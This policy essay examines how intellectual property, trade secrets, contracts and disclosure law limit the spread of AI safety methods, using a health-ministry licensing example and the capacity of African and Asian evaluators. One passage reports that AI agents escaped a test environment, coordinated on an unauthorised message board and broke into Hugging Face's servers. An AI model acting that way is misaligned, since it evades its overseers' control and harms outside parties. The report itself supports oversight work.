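A language model usually consists of two files. One is a short program that runs the model, and copyright protects it like any other software. The other holds the weights, which are numbers, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* explains why copyright fits them badly. The training process sets the numbers, rather than a person, and the people who run it can't predict or explain most of the result. Each number also does a technical job that no other number could do, and the EU's Court of Justice has refused copyright where function dictates form. But a compiled program also consists of numbers that people can't read, and copyright protects it. The people who choose the data and supervise the training might also have enough control to count as authors.

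American law leans against copyright in weights because it requires a human author, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide from the law firm Sidley Austin. By the middle of 2026, no American court had squarely found that copyright covers weights. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, also treats copyright in a neural network as limited to the code. Even if a court ruled that copyright covers weights, they would still fall outside Article 31. A different article of TRIPS lets governments write exceptions into copyright law, but an exception only excuses copying, and the ministry doesn't have the weights to copy.

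The clearest ruling comes from China, where Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect in June 2020 that turns users into cartoon characters as they film themselves. Seven weeks later a rival app, B612, launched a very similar one, and Douyin's owner sued. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports that the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found in March 2025 that the two models had almost the same structure and parameters. The court held that copyright did not protect Douyin's model but that the rival had competed unfairly by using it. According to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the country's top court put the case on a list that guides other judges. The ruling protects a company against a competitor that takes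 its model, but not against one that trains a similar model itself.

The EU has a separate 15-year right that lets people who invest heavily in a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. The Wolters Kluwer article argues that weights might qualify, since the definition of a database includes collections of numbers and the Court of Justice has read it broadly enough to cover a map. But the investment has to go into collecting existing material, and training looks more like creating new material. The article answers that the weights represent information already present in the training data. This argument is ingenious, but a court could easily reject it. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, so it might help a French developer but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

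If neither copyright nor the database right covers the weights of an open-weight model, the developer's licence terms are only a contract. Someone who gets the file from another user without agreeing to the terms may not be bound by them.

Patent law doesn't fit any better. Chambers notes that US law doesn't allow patents on bare numbers. A training method can qualify, but only if it improves how the computer or model works. In 2025 an appeals court rejected patents that applied ordinary machine learning to television schedules, because they didn't improve the machine learning. The patent office has since told its examiners not to reject AI claims as a class.

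A patent on a training method might still cover the weights indirectly. Under Article 28 of TRIPS, a patent on a process extends to whatever the process directly produces. A US appeals court has limited the US version of that rule to physical goods, which would exclude weights, but courts in other countries may disagree. If such a patent did cover weights, a compulsory licence would let the ministry use a copy it already had but would not oblige the developer to supply one.

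Trade secret law is the best fit for weights that a developer keeps on its own servers, because it can protect bare numbers. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites lawyers who say AI companies are turning to trade secret suits because they have few other protections. These suits can be hard to win. In June 2026 a judge dismissed, for the second time, a claim by Elon Musk's xAI that OpenAI had encouraged the staff it poached to steal secrets. The judge reasoned that asking new employees about their past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

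That leaves contract, and The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, which looks at Indian, British and European law, calls contract drafting the last real line of defence for weights. A compulsory licence has nothing to override in either case. The ministry lacks the weights because the developer hasn't handed them over, and suspending any legal right would not change that.

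### What AI developers patent

Safety techniques are easier to patent than weights, but several leading AI developers file few patents. The data firm IFI Claims counted 27 American applications by OpenAI in 2025 and seven by Anthropic, against 671 by Google and 585 by Microsoft, according to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate*. xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek filed none. Large Chinese companies file many, and Huawei applied for more AI patents worldwide than any other company except Samsung.

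These totals cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show who patents safety techniques. But if only 4 per cent of Google's applications concerned safety, Google would have filed as many safety applications that year as OpenAI filed in total.

PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) is the most detailed look at one developer. It covers all 69 of OpenAI's patent families, each a set of filings in different countries or forms that protect one invention. OpenAI had filed 49 of them itself and acquired the rest with two start-ups. PatentVest found none on model design, training recipes or alignment, meaning the methods that make a model behave as intended. It concluded that OpenAI patents what competitors can see, such as the way ChatGPT edits a document, and keeps the rest secret. Anthropic owned about 17 families but had filed only one itself, on an agent that operates a computer.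 It bought most of the others, some of which began at IBM.

PatentVest's own list doesn't quite support the claim that safety is missing, because at least four of the filings it describes would interest someone who wanted to make an AI system safer.

| OpenAI filing | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **US2024362421A1** | Application | A classifier that flags sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content, and a way of training it |
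| **US12387007B2** | Granted | A small model that removes personal information from text, trained by a larger one |
| **US12406207B2** | Granted | A platform for building custom assistants, with an automatic check that each one follows OpenAI's policies |
| **US2025348183A1** | Application | An agent that controls a computer, with a filter that blocks dangerous actions |

PatentVest is probably right about alignment in the narrow sense and wrong if "safety" includes monitoring and filtering. Monitoring tools are also what a health ministry would most want to copy. However, the analysts worked mostly from the descriptive part of each patent, and the claims, which set its legal limits, are usually narrower. Applications also stay confidential for about 18 months, so most of what OpenAI had filed since early 2025 was not yet public.

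PatentVest takes Anthropic's similar behaviour as a sign that leading developers generally leave the science unpatented. Google is an exception, with American patents on the attention-based design behind today's language models and on distillation, which Lee's *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) traces to Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. A safety method built on Google's research may therefore need a patent search even if the method's inventors never applied for a patent.

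### When a published method is free to use

If inventors publish a method without patenting it, anyone in any country can use it, because nobody can later patent something the public already knows. OpenAI's early work on training models with human feedback is free to use for this reason.

A ministry should still check for patents before relying on a paper. Inventors can file a patent application before they publish, and in the United States they can also file up to a year afterwards. *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes how the company built its moderation classifier, including a method for finding rare examples to train on. The moderation application in the table appears to cover much of the same work. Someone who read only the paper could reasonably assume that the method was free to use.

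A developer that never files a patent can still infringe someone else's. In November 2026 a Texas company sued Anthropic, claiming it had infringed patents on attention when training Claude, according to Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*. A ministry that trains its own model can also infringe a patent that is in force in its country.

### OpenAI's patent pledge

OpenAI has also pledged, in *Our approach to patents* (2025), "to only use our patents defensively". The pledge holds as long as the other party does not threaten or assert a claim against OpenAI, start a proceeding against it, help anyone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

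The exceptions are not limited to patent disputes, so a hospital that sued OpenAI over a data leak could lose the protection, as could a government whose privacy regulator opened an investigation. A ministry that applied for a compulsory licence would arguably be starting a proceeding against OpenAI, which would end the permission it already had to use the patents without one.

The exception for harm is even vaguer. A competitor that takes customers from OpenAI harms it in the ordinary sense of the word, and OpenAI would say the same of a company that distilled its models. The pledge doesn't define "defensively" either, so a company might call a lawsuit defensive because it protects its market.

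OpenAI's pledge has no end date, no notice period, and no disclaimer like the one that an English judge took as reserving Moderna's right to withdraw. These omissions could help somebody who relied on the pledge. But the judge found no contract in Moderna's case, and a court could find none in OpenAI's, since users give nothing in return for the promise. If OpenAI sold a patent, the buyer might not be bound by the pledge either.

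If a ministry wants to copy a monitoring method and has no quarrel with OpenAI, its engineers could reasonably start work on the strength of the pledge. A ministry planning to run the method in every clinic for ten years should ask for a written licence. The pledge covers only patents, so it doesn't provide files, data sets or explanations.

### Is distillation lawful?

When a model runs on someone else's servers, distillation is the closest an outsider can come to analysing a pill in a laboratory. American officials call large-scale distillation by Chinese companies theft, but it is much less clear whether the practice is illegal.

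Copyright and patent law are unlikely to stop distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that a distiller never sees the model's code, and that American law gives no copyright in text that a machine wrote by itself. Collecting answers also does not, by itself, use the teacher model's patented methods.

Lawyers disagree about how trade secret law applies to distillation. American law treats reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product as a proper way to learn its secrets, and a distiller who pays for an account and studies the model's answers seems to be doing just that. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) explains the opposing argument that the developer sold only controlled access to the model, and the distiller uses that access to extract what the developer chose to hold back.

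The closest precedent is a 2020 American appeals court ruling about insurance quotes. Compulife ran a website where anyone could get a quote for free, and its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. The court ruled that although each quote was public, using a bot to take more than any human could might be an improper way to acquire the whole collection. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj thinks the ruling doesn't cover distillation, because Compulife's secret was a database that the bot partly copied, whereas distillation copies no database.

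Sokhansanj has the stronger argument. A distiller ends up with a model that behaves like the original, and trade secret law has never protected the way a product behaves. But no court had decided this question when Tishler wrote in May 2026, and the number of answers collected could sway a judge. A ministry that sent 50,000 test messages to a classifier would collect about a thousandth as many answers as the bot did.

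European law also leaves room for distillation. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, which gives a British and European view, doubts that answers available to thousands of users can be confidential, and notes that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows some reverse engineering. Contracts can restrict that freedom, however. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract law the real battleground, because most leading developers' terms forbid competitors from distilling their models.

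A distiller that breaks the terms can be sued for damages and lose its account. Tishler considers it an open question whether a breach also turns lawful study into misappropriation. Governments can weaken such terms. EU law, for example, overrides contracts that forbid a lawful user of a program to observe and test how it works. A country could pass a similar rule for people who study AI systems to make them safer, but the developer could still refuse them an account.

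How the distiller gets access therefore matters most, as Lee also concludes. Using false names or stolen passwords may break computer crime laws, even where the distillation itself is legal. In the United States, breaking a website's terms is generally not a computer crime, according to Sokhansanj, but using false accounts to get around a block might be.

Congress may settle the matter for foreign companies before the courts do. A House bill would publish a list of those that extract American models and authorise sanctions on them, Just Security reports. *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (Bloomberg News, 2026) describes a draft that was aimed at China and Russia and relied on the export blacklist and emergency economic powers. Senators from both parties introduced their own version, the BLADE Act, in August (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues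 Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). The administration's own position is awkward, because in September it told a court that training AI on copyrighted writing is fair use, about a week before its security agencies denounced Chinese companies for training on American models. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that it cannot hold both positions.

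Copying software by watching what it does is also getting cheaper. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) reports that PhotoCraft, an imitation of Adobe Photoshop built with AI agents, matched the original's rendering on 146 of 170 test files after about two weeks. Agents can also take apart the compiled code of programs that run on the user's device. On one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 57 per cent of such problems at about $13.50 each, although it refused some of them. An older model had solved 4 per cent four months earlier.

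A safety classifier inside a phone app may therefore not stay secret for long. A classifier on the developer's server is easier to keep secret, because outsiders can see how it responds to requests but not how it works.

### A worked example

Suppose the ministry's clinic assistant runs on an American developer's model. The servers are in the United States, and a subsidiary in the ministry's capital sells the subscriptions. A classifier on the same servers blocks dangerous medical advice before nurses see it. The ministry wants to run the model and classifier on its own computers, but the developer refuses. Brazil was in a similar position with Merck's HIV drug efavirenz.

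The ministry's lawyers would first look for patents. They would find an American patent on the method for training the classifier and none on the weights of either model. The drug was simpler in this respect, because Merck held a Brazilian patent that the government could name and override. Drug companies file for patents in many countries because they expect to sell the same molecule there for years.

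If the developer has no patent in the ministry's country, the ministry can use the method without a licence or a fee, as some governments did with HIV drugs that they believed had no local patent. A contractor in California would infringe the developer's American patent, so the ministry should have the classifier trained at home or in another country without a patent.

If the developer does have a local patent, the ministry could probably issue the licence under Article 31 without negotiating first, because the clinics are public and free. At the 6 per cent royalty that India first set for sorafenib, the ministry would owe $6,000 a year on a classifier that cost $100,000 a year to run, though the developer could argue that the licence was worth more.

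The licence gives the ministry permission to use the patented system and a description of it. American examiners reject AI patent applications that don't explain how the system reaches its results, but they don't require applicants to hand over their training data. The ministry would therefore have to build its own data set. If its nurses labelled 50,000 messages at 30 seconds each, the work would take about 417 hours, or about ten weeks for one person working full time. The result might suit the clinics better than the original, because the messages would be in the patients' own languages.

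Somebody must then check that the copy works. Generic pills are tested on volunteers, but the ministry could run its classifier and the developer's on the same messages and compare the results, if the contract allows it. It could also use public tests. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* describes a set of labelled examples released with the company's improved moderation service. The service was free, but only for checking output from OpenAI's own models, so a ministry with an open-weight model couldn't use it.

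On these facts, the classifier resembles a pill because a competent team can copy it from the published description in a few months, and a compulsory licence would remove any legal obstacle.

The ministry would rather have the developer's own classifier, trained on millions of real attempts to get past it, and it also wants the model's weights. These are trade secrets under Article 39 of TRIPS, and it is unsettled whether the agreement allows compulsory licences for them. The country's medicines regulator might already hold some of a drug company's trade secrets, but no regulator there holds a file on the model.

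**Servers abroad.** A court in the ministry's country can give orders about people and property there, but the weights are on servers abroad. Compulsory licensing of an HIV drug never required the patent owner to ship anything, and any pharmacy in Brazil could supply a sample of efavirenz. With a model, only its answers enter the ministry's country. Washington might also forbid the transfer of the weights, since it has already cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models once.

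The ministry could try ordering the developer's local subsidiary to produce the weights. The subsidiary's sales staff don't have them, and a subsidiary usually can't make its parent hand things over. A court could fine it, but if the whole business in that country earns $5 million a year, the parent will close the office rather than give up a model worth billions. Drug companies' subsidiaries are more exposed to such orders, since they may have stock in a local warehouse and a licence to sell it.

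The developer might claim that the demand breaks a trade agreement. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from requiring another member's companies to provide source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling or using software. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower clause that covers only mass-market software and does not affect court orders in patent disputes.

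Neither clause mentions weights. A developer would argue that weights amount to the algorithm, and the government would reply that nobody wrote them as source code. The developer would benefit from a broad view of source code that it has trouble defending in copyright law. Both agreements exempt government procurement from these clauses, so the ministry could still ask for source code as a term of purchase. The CPTPP leaves more room for compulsory licences on medicines, since it states that its intellectual property chapter does not limit members' rights under Article 31.

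A licence for the classifier method might draw the kind of US complaint that Thailand and India received. A demand for weights would probably bring a harsher response, since Congress is already considering sanctions on companies that only copy a model's answers. The developer could also switch off the assistant the same day, and no other company supplies its model. When Abbott withheld new drugs from Thailand, by contrast, patients kept the medicines they already had, and Indian factories went on supplying copies of efavirenz.

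The ministry could therefore get the classifier method with or without a licence, but it should give up on the developer's weights. The first condition that successful drug licences had in common was a patent for the government to override, and no patent covers the weights. The ministry would do better to download an open-weight model, which may be several months behind the developer's, and put its own classifier in front of it.

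### Other ways to reach secrets

Governments can get at some secrets without a compulsory licence, mainly by setting conditions before a company needs something from them.

**Disclosure duties** require a company to tell a regulator or the public certain things. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Officials must keep what they learn confidential, so other countries' ministries gain little unless the Commission publishes its findings. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers may black out trade secrets, but ministries anywhere can read the rest. Disclosure duties work well for obtaining test results and incident reports but poorly for obtaining training recipes or weights.

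Patent law could also require more disclosure. Someone who patents a new microorganism often has to deposit a living sample, because a written description would not let another laboratory recreate it. A country could similarly require anyone who patents a classifier to deposit the trained classifier or its data. The deposit would become available along with the patent, which would make a compulsory licence much more useful. However, many developers would stop filing patents and rely on secrecy.

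Conditions on funding and purchasing work better because the company accepts them in advance. A public body that funds a monitoring tool can require the developer to release the trained classifier and its labelled examples along with the paper. A ministry buying an assistant can require the supplier to leave a copy of the classifier with an independent agent in the country, who would release it if the service stopped. Software buyers have used such arrangements for decades. A developer is unlikely to hand over a leading model's weights this way for one small contract, but a classifier is much less valuable to its owner.

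Control over market access gives governments similar leverage, and larger markets give them more. When Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then returned with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. These changes were easy for OpenAI to make. It would have refused a demand for weights, and might not have responded to a country with a tenth of Italy's customers. Several small countries would have a better chance if they bought together, as some do for medicines.

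**A negotiated licence** is the only one of these instruments that can provide the engineers' help as well as the files. The ministry could get the developer's classifier, regular updates and a few weeks of staff training in return for a fee and a promise not to pass the classifier on. The developer would keep the classifier secret and could stop the updates if the ministry leaked it. It might accept a low price from a country that would otherwise buy nothing, as drug companies do through the Medicines Patent Pool. The ministry should insist on keeping the last version it received if the developer or its government ends the deal.

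## What keeps AI safety knowledge from spreading

Even if the developer gave away its classifier, the health ministry would need a competent local team to test the assistant in the nurses' own language, write a policy that suits local clinics and notice when an update breaks something. Two such teams might have five engineers each, one in Nairobi and the other in Jakarta. Kenya's government AI safety institute belongs to the international network of such institutes, but Indonesia, with about 280 million people, is not a member.

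### What developers publish and hold back

Both teams can read much for free, including most of the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published since 2022. But the companies decide what to publish and when. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic. The newspaper did not say the policy was aimed at safety work. If the policy did delay a safety method, the makers of open-weight models, who are only about four months behind, might get it too late.

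*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models, using 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31. The size of the fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed the indicators for the first time, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes, and had added companies not scored before, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

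A safety team in Jakarta would care most about test results. Companies usually publish the results of their risk tests, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being safe, and the team can't tell from the published score whether this happened.

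A team can have a complete copy of an open-weight model and still know little about how its developer trained it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of such models, averaged 30 on the index. The index also covers matters such as energy use and data labour, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is hiding safety methods.

### Disclosure laws and trade secrets

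New laws require developers to disclose some of this information, but mostly to officials. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and give the technical documentation confidentially to the European Commission on request. The public gets a summary of the training data that, according to the Act's introduction, is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets.

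California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, makes a similar compromise. A developer that blacks out trade secrets in its published safety documents must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The public can't obtain those reports through records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary once a year. Officials in Sacramento may therefore know in detail how a model failed while hospitals in Nairobi that use the same model have to wait for the summary.

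Confidentiality also limits what engineers can tell people outside their company. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

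Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

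The public can't tell which account is right because the messages that would settle this are confidential. The researchers also fear that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, since employees who don't know exactly what they're allowed to share will probably share less.

California's law protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act on it. It does not cover reports to independent evaluators like METR, so an employee who tells an evaluator more than the company wanted would have to rely on other laws or the employer's goodwill for protection.

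### Who can test the models

Anyone with a paid account can send prompts to a commercial model. They can use the answers to check whether a clinic assistant gives bad advice in Swahili, but not to find out why. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, gives the example of a classifier that reads a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Outsiders can't build one for a closed model unless the developer gives them deeper access. The panel also found that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

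People who probe AI models also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, according to research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers have called for a "safe harbour", a promise by developers not to punish good-faith testing.

Adan and colleagues studied who did what in the government institutes' three published joint tests. Kenya's staff began by annotating models' answers. In a 2025 test of AI agents, they also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Swahili and contributed to the analysis. Singapore and Britain led that test, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Having one institute run everything is efficient and keeps results comparable, but the Nairobi team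 will need to run tests itself when a hospital's supplier updates its model.

The same study examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025. In some of them, African researchers designed the tests but someone else controlled the computing, the money or access to the models. None of those projects had more than partial independence, where independence means the freedom to choose what to test, publish the results and continue the work. The sample is small and includes only well-documented projects, so it can't show how common the problem is.

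Donors could learn from how Adan and colleagues classify funding. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They treat credits from a cloud company as only partly under the evaluator's control because the company can withdraw them. A team that tests a company's models with that company's credits has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

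### Computers, staff and language

Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5 per cent of African AI specialists have adequate computing resources. They also cite research showing that people who work in languages with little digital text pay more for the same useful output. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and models tend to split such languages into more tokens. If a Swahili sentence takes twice as many tokens as its English equivalent, testing a model on it costs about twice as much. Prices are usually in dollars, so a fall in the Kenyan shilling raises the cost further.

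Governments may not be able to make up the difference. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that high public debt leaves much of the developing world little money for costly AI policies. Even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, according to the UN panel. Few people anywhere have done safety research on the most advanced models, and the leading developers can pay them far more than a Kenyan ministry can.

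Language is a more basic problem, because safeguards tend to work worse outside English. The most careful evidence comes from a multilingual test run jointly by government institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models with prompts in ten languages and people then checked the answers. Safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent. In Swahili and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

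*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller test of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, another open-weight model. On 75 harmful requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili. If it were equally likely to fail in either language, the chance of all eight failures being in Swahili would be about 1 in 256. However, software did the translation and judged the answers, so the exact rate could be wrong.

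Existing tests in a language can also give false reassurance. Kenya's Swahili tests of AI agents cover fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) warns that someone who heard about these tests might conclude that Swahili safety had been covered, although they don't measure whether a chatbot will produce harmful content or give in to a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat its safeguards. The multilingual test covered some of these risks but ran each Swahili prompt only once, and neither it nor Kenya's tests covered medical advice.

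Much of this Swahili material doesn't exist, because nobody has paid people to write it. No developer is keeping any of it secret.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

A new American rule on advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule would stop people getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

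The threshold is 12 million points on the scale American regulators use to rate chips, equal to roughly 760 of NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 chip that scores about 15,800. A team testing a medium-sized open-weight model needs one or two, and Kenya isn't under an arms embargo anyway. Some African countries are, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but a Congolese safety team is very unlikely to need 760 chips.

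Indonesia is more affected because another part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips there, as it does for Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS was concerned that buyers in these countries might pass chips on to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are generally exempt, although the exporter must report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian university that wants the same chips needs one. The Jakarta team can still rent computing power, but probably only from a foreign company that could cut off its access.

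The rule also formally removed an export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the next administration had said it would not enforce. Even without that category, the government can restrict access to models, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June.

### What a free tool costs to use

Safety teams anywhere can already use a lot of material. They can read published papers and download OpenAI's safeguard classifiers and Meta's Llama Guard, a family of models that label messages as safe or unsafe. They can also learn from other people's failures through the public databases of AI incidents kept by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and through reports such as METR's on the Hugging Face break-in. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about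 700 had joined the attack. Anyone who runs AI agents can read the report and check whether their own are as isolated as they think.

Using these resources still takes money and time. Suppose the Nairobi team wants to test the clinic assistant with Moonshot, the free open-source toolkit that Singapore's institute used for the multilingual test. The full English set has 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The institutes translated the prompts into Swahili and other languages, though some translations were incomplete. Even with all 699 in Swahili, the team would need to write perhaps 300 more on medical advice. The costs in the table are illustrative and assume that the assistant runs on an open-weight model with about 27 billion weights.

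| What the team needs | Where it gets it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Toolkit and general prompts** | Free download | Nothing |
| **The assistant's model, and a second model to judge its answers** | Free download | Nothing |
| **Hardware** | One rented data-centre chip for 15 hours, at $3 an hour | $45 |
| **300 prompts about medical advice** | Nurses, at 15 minutes a prompt | 75 hours |
| **Human checks on all 999 answers** | Two Swahili speakers, at 3 minutes an answer each | 100 hours |
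| **Set-up and analysis** | One engineer for two weeks | 80 hours |

The work comes to 255 hours, more than six weeks for one person. At $10 an hour, staff would cost $2,550, and computing would make up less than 2 per cent of the total cost. The team could save up to 100 hours by letting the second model judge the answers alone, but this is risky because Swahili was one of three languages in which the AI judge disagreed most with people in the institutes' tests of AI agents.

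Compute is therefore not the main problem for a simple test like this one. It matters much more for retraining a model or testing agents on long tasks. The UN panel also points out that realistic environments for testing agents cost far more to build than a quiz.

If the assistant ran on a closed model, the team would pay for each answer instead of renting a chip. The cost could still be modest, but the team would have to test again after every update.

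### Bodies meant to help

The most practical help so far has come from the network of government institutes. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only one that isn't rich. A year later the members made Britain the network's coordinator and dropped "safety" from its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

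Most of the network's output is information that non-members can also use. Besides the joint tests, it has published a list of practices for automated testing that its members agree on, introduced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first full guidance document, completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul that year. The guidance tells outside evaluators how to choose a test, keep the settings comparable and find a model's full abilities. France's institute also advised evaluators with few resources to first decide what choice the results will inform and then begin with a light test. The Jakarta team can use all of this even though Indonesia is not a member, but the documents do not provide computers,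 staff or access to closed models.

The UN's efforts are at an earlier stage. Its scientific panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves unclear how the panel secures its independence. Even so, the report gives governments without their own experts a free summary of the evidence.

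Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance that month, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN ODET lists sustained investment, knowledge-sharing and access to technology among the points on which participants' views were converging, but doesn't say who would pay. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

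The UN secretary-general has proposed a Global Fund on AI. Shortly before the dialogue, he said he would soon present proposals to help countries build capacity (United Nations, 2026). The trust fund that Bogantes Zamora and Finlay favoured was still a proposal in September. They also wanted a formal channel for the panel's evidence to reach the dialogue, which next meets in New York in May 2027.

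At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers promised to strengthen testing across languages and cultures, and to share anonymised information about how people use AI. These promises are useful to both teams but not binding. The Nairobi team can judge the first by whether developers' safety reports start to include results in Swahili, with enough detail to repeat the tests.

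### How much intellectual property explains

No study has measured how much of the gap between these teams and the leading developers comes from intellectual property. But if every patent on a safety technique lapsed, neither team would gain much, because patents cover few of the methods they want and probably don't apply in their countries.

Abolishing trade secret law would also have a limited effect, because developers could still keep weights on their own servers and refuse to explain their methods. It would mainly let staff who changed jobs use more of what they knew, though employers could still rely on contracts and dismiss staff who talked.

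Developers would help much more by voluntarily publishing everything they know about safety. Other teams would get repeatable tests, labelled examples of real attacks and full incident reports, which could save them months of trial and error. But someone would still have to write any missing test questions in Swahili or Indonesian.

Suppose instead that a donor gave each team $1 million a year for five years, with no conditions on what it could test or publish. Each could pay its engineers, hire nurses and native speakers to write and check prompts, and regularly test the open-weight models that local hospitals use. But it would still need the developer's permission to inspect a closed model or to test one before release.

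How much intellectual property matters depends on the team's task. A team trying to make a clinic assistant safe is held back mostly by a lack of money, staff and local data. Teams that want to judge the most advanced models independently mainly need access, which the developers control. Trade secret law and contracts support that control, but it rests mainly on physical possession of the weights. Governments sometimes restrict access as well.

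## Can safety knowledge be shared without spreading dangerous capability?

Developers and governments that restrict access to AI often cite the risk of misuse, a concern that hardly came up over HIV drugs. When a country copied efavirenz, its patients got healthier, and nobody feared that the drug would strengthen its army. AI safety researchers, however, often use the same models and techniques as the people who make AI more powerful. If a method for making a model safer also made it better at writing malicious software, publishing the method could help an attacker, and its developer would have a reason other than profit to keep it secret.

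Patents are of little use to a developer who worries that sharing safety knowledge will spread dangerous capability, because patent offices publish patented inventions. A compulsory licence for a patented safety technique would spread almost no information that a rival couldn't already read. The worry applies much more to trade secrets, unpublished know-how and model weights.

### Where safety and capability overlap

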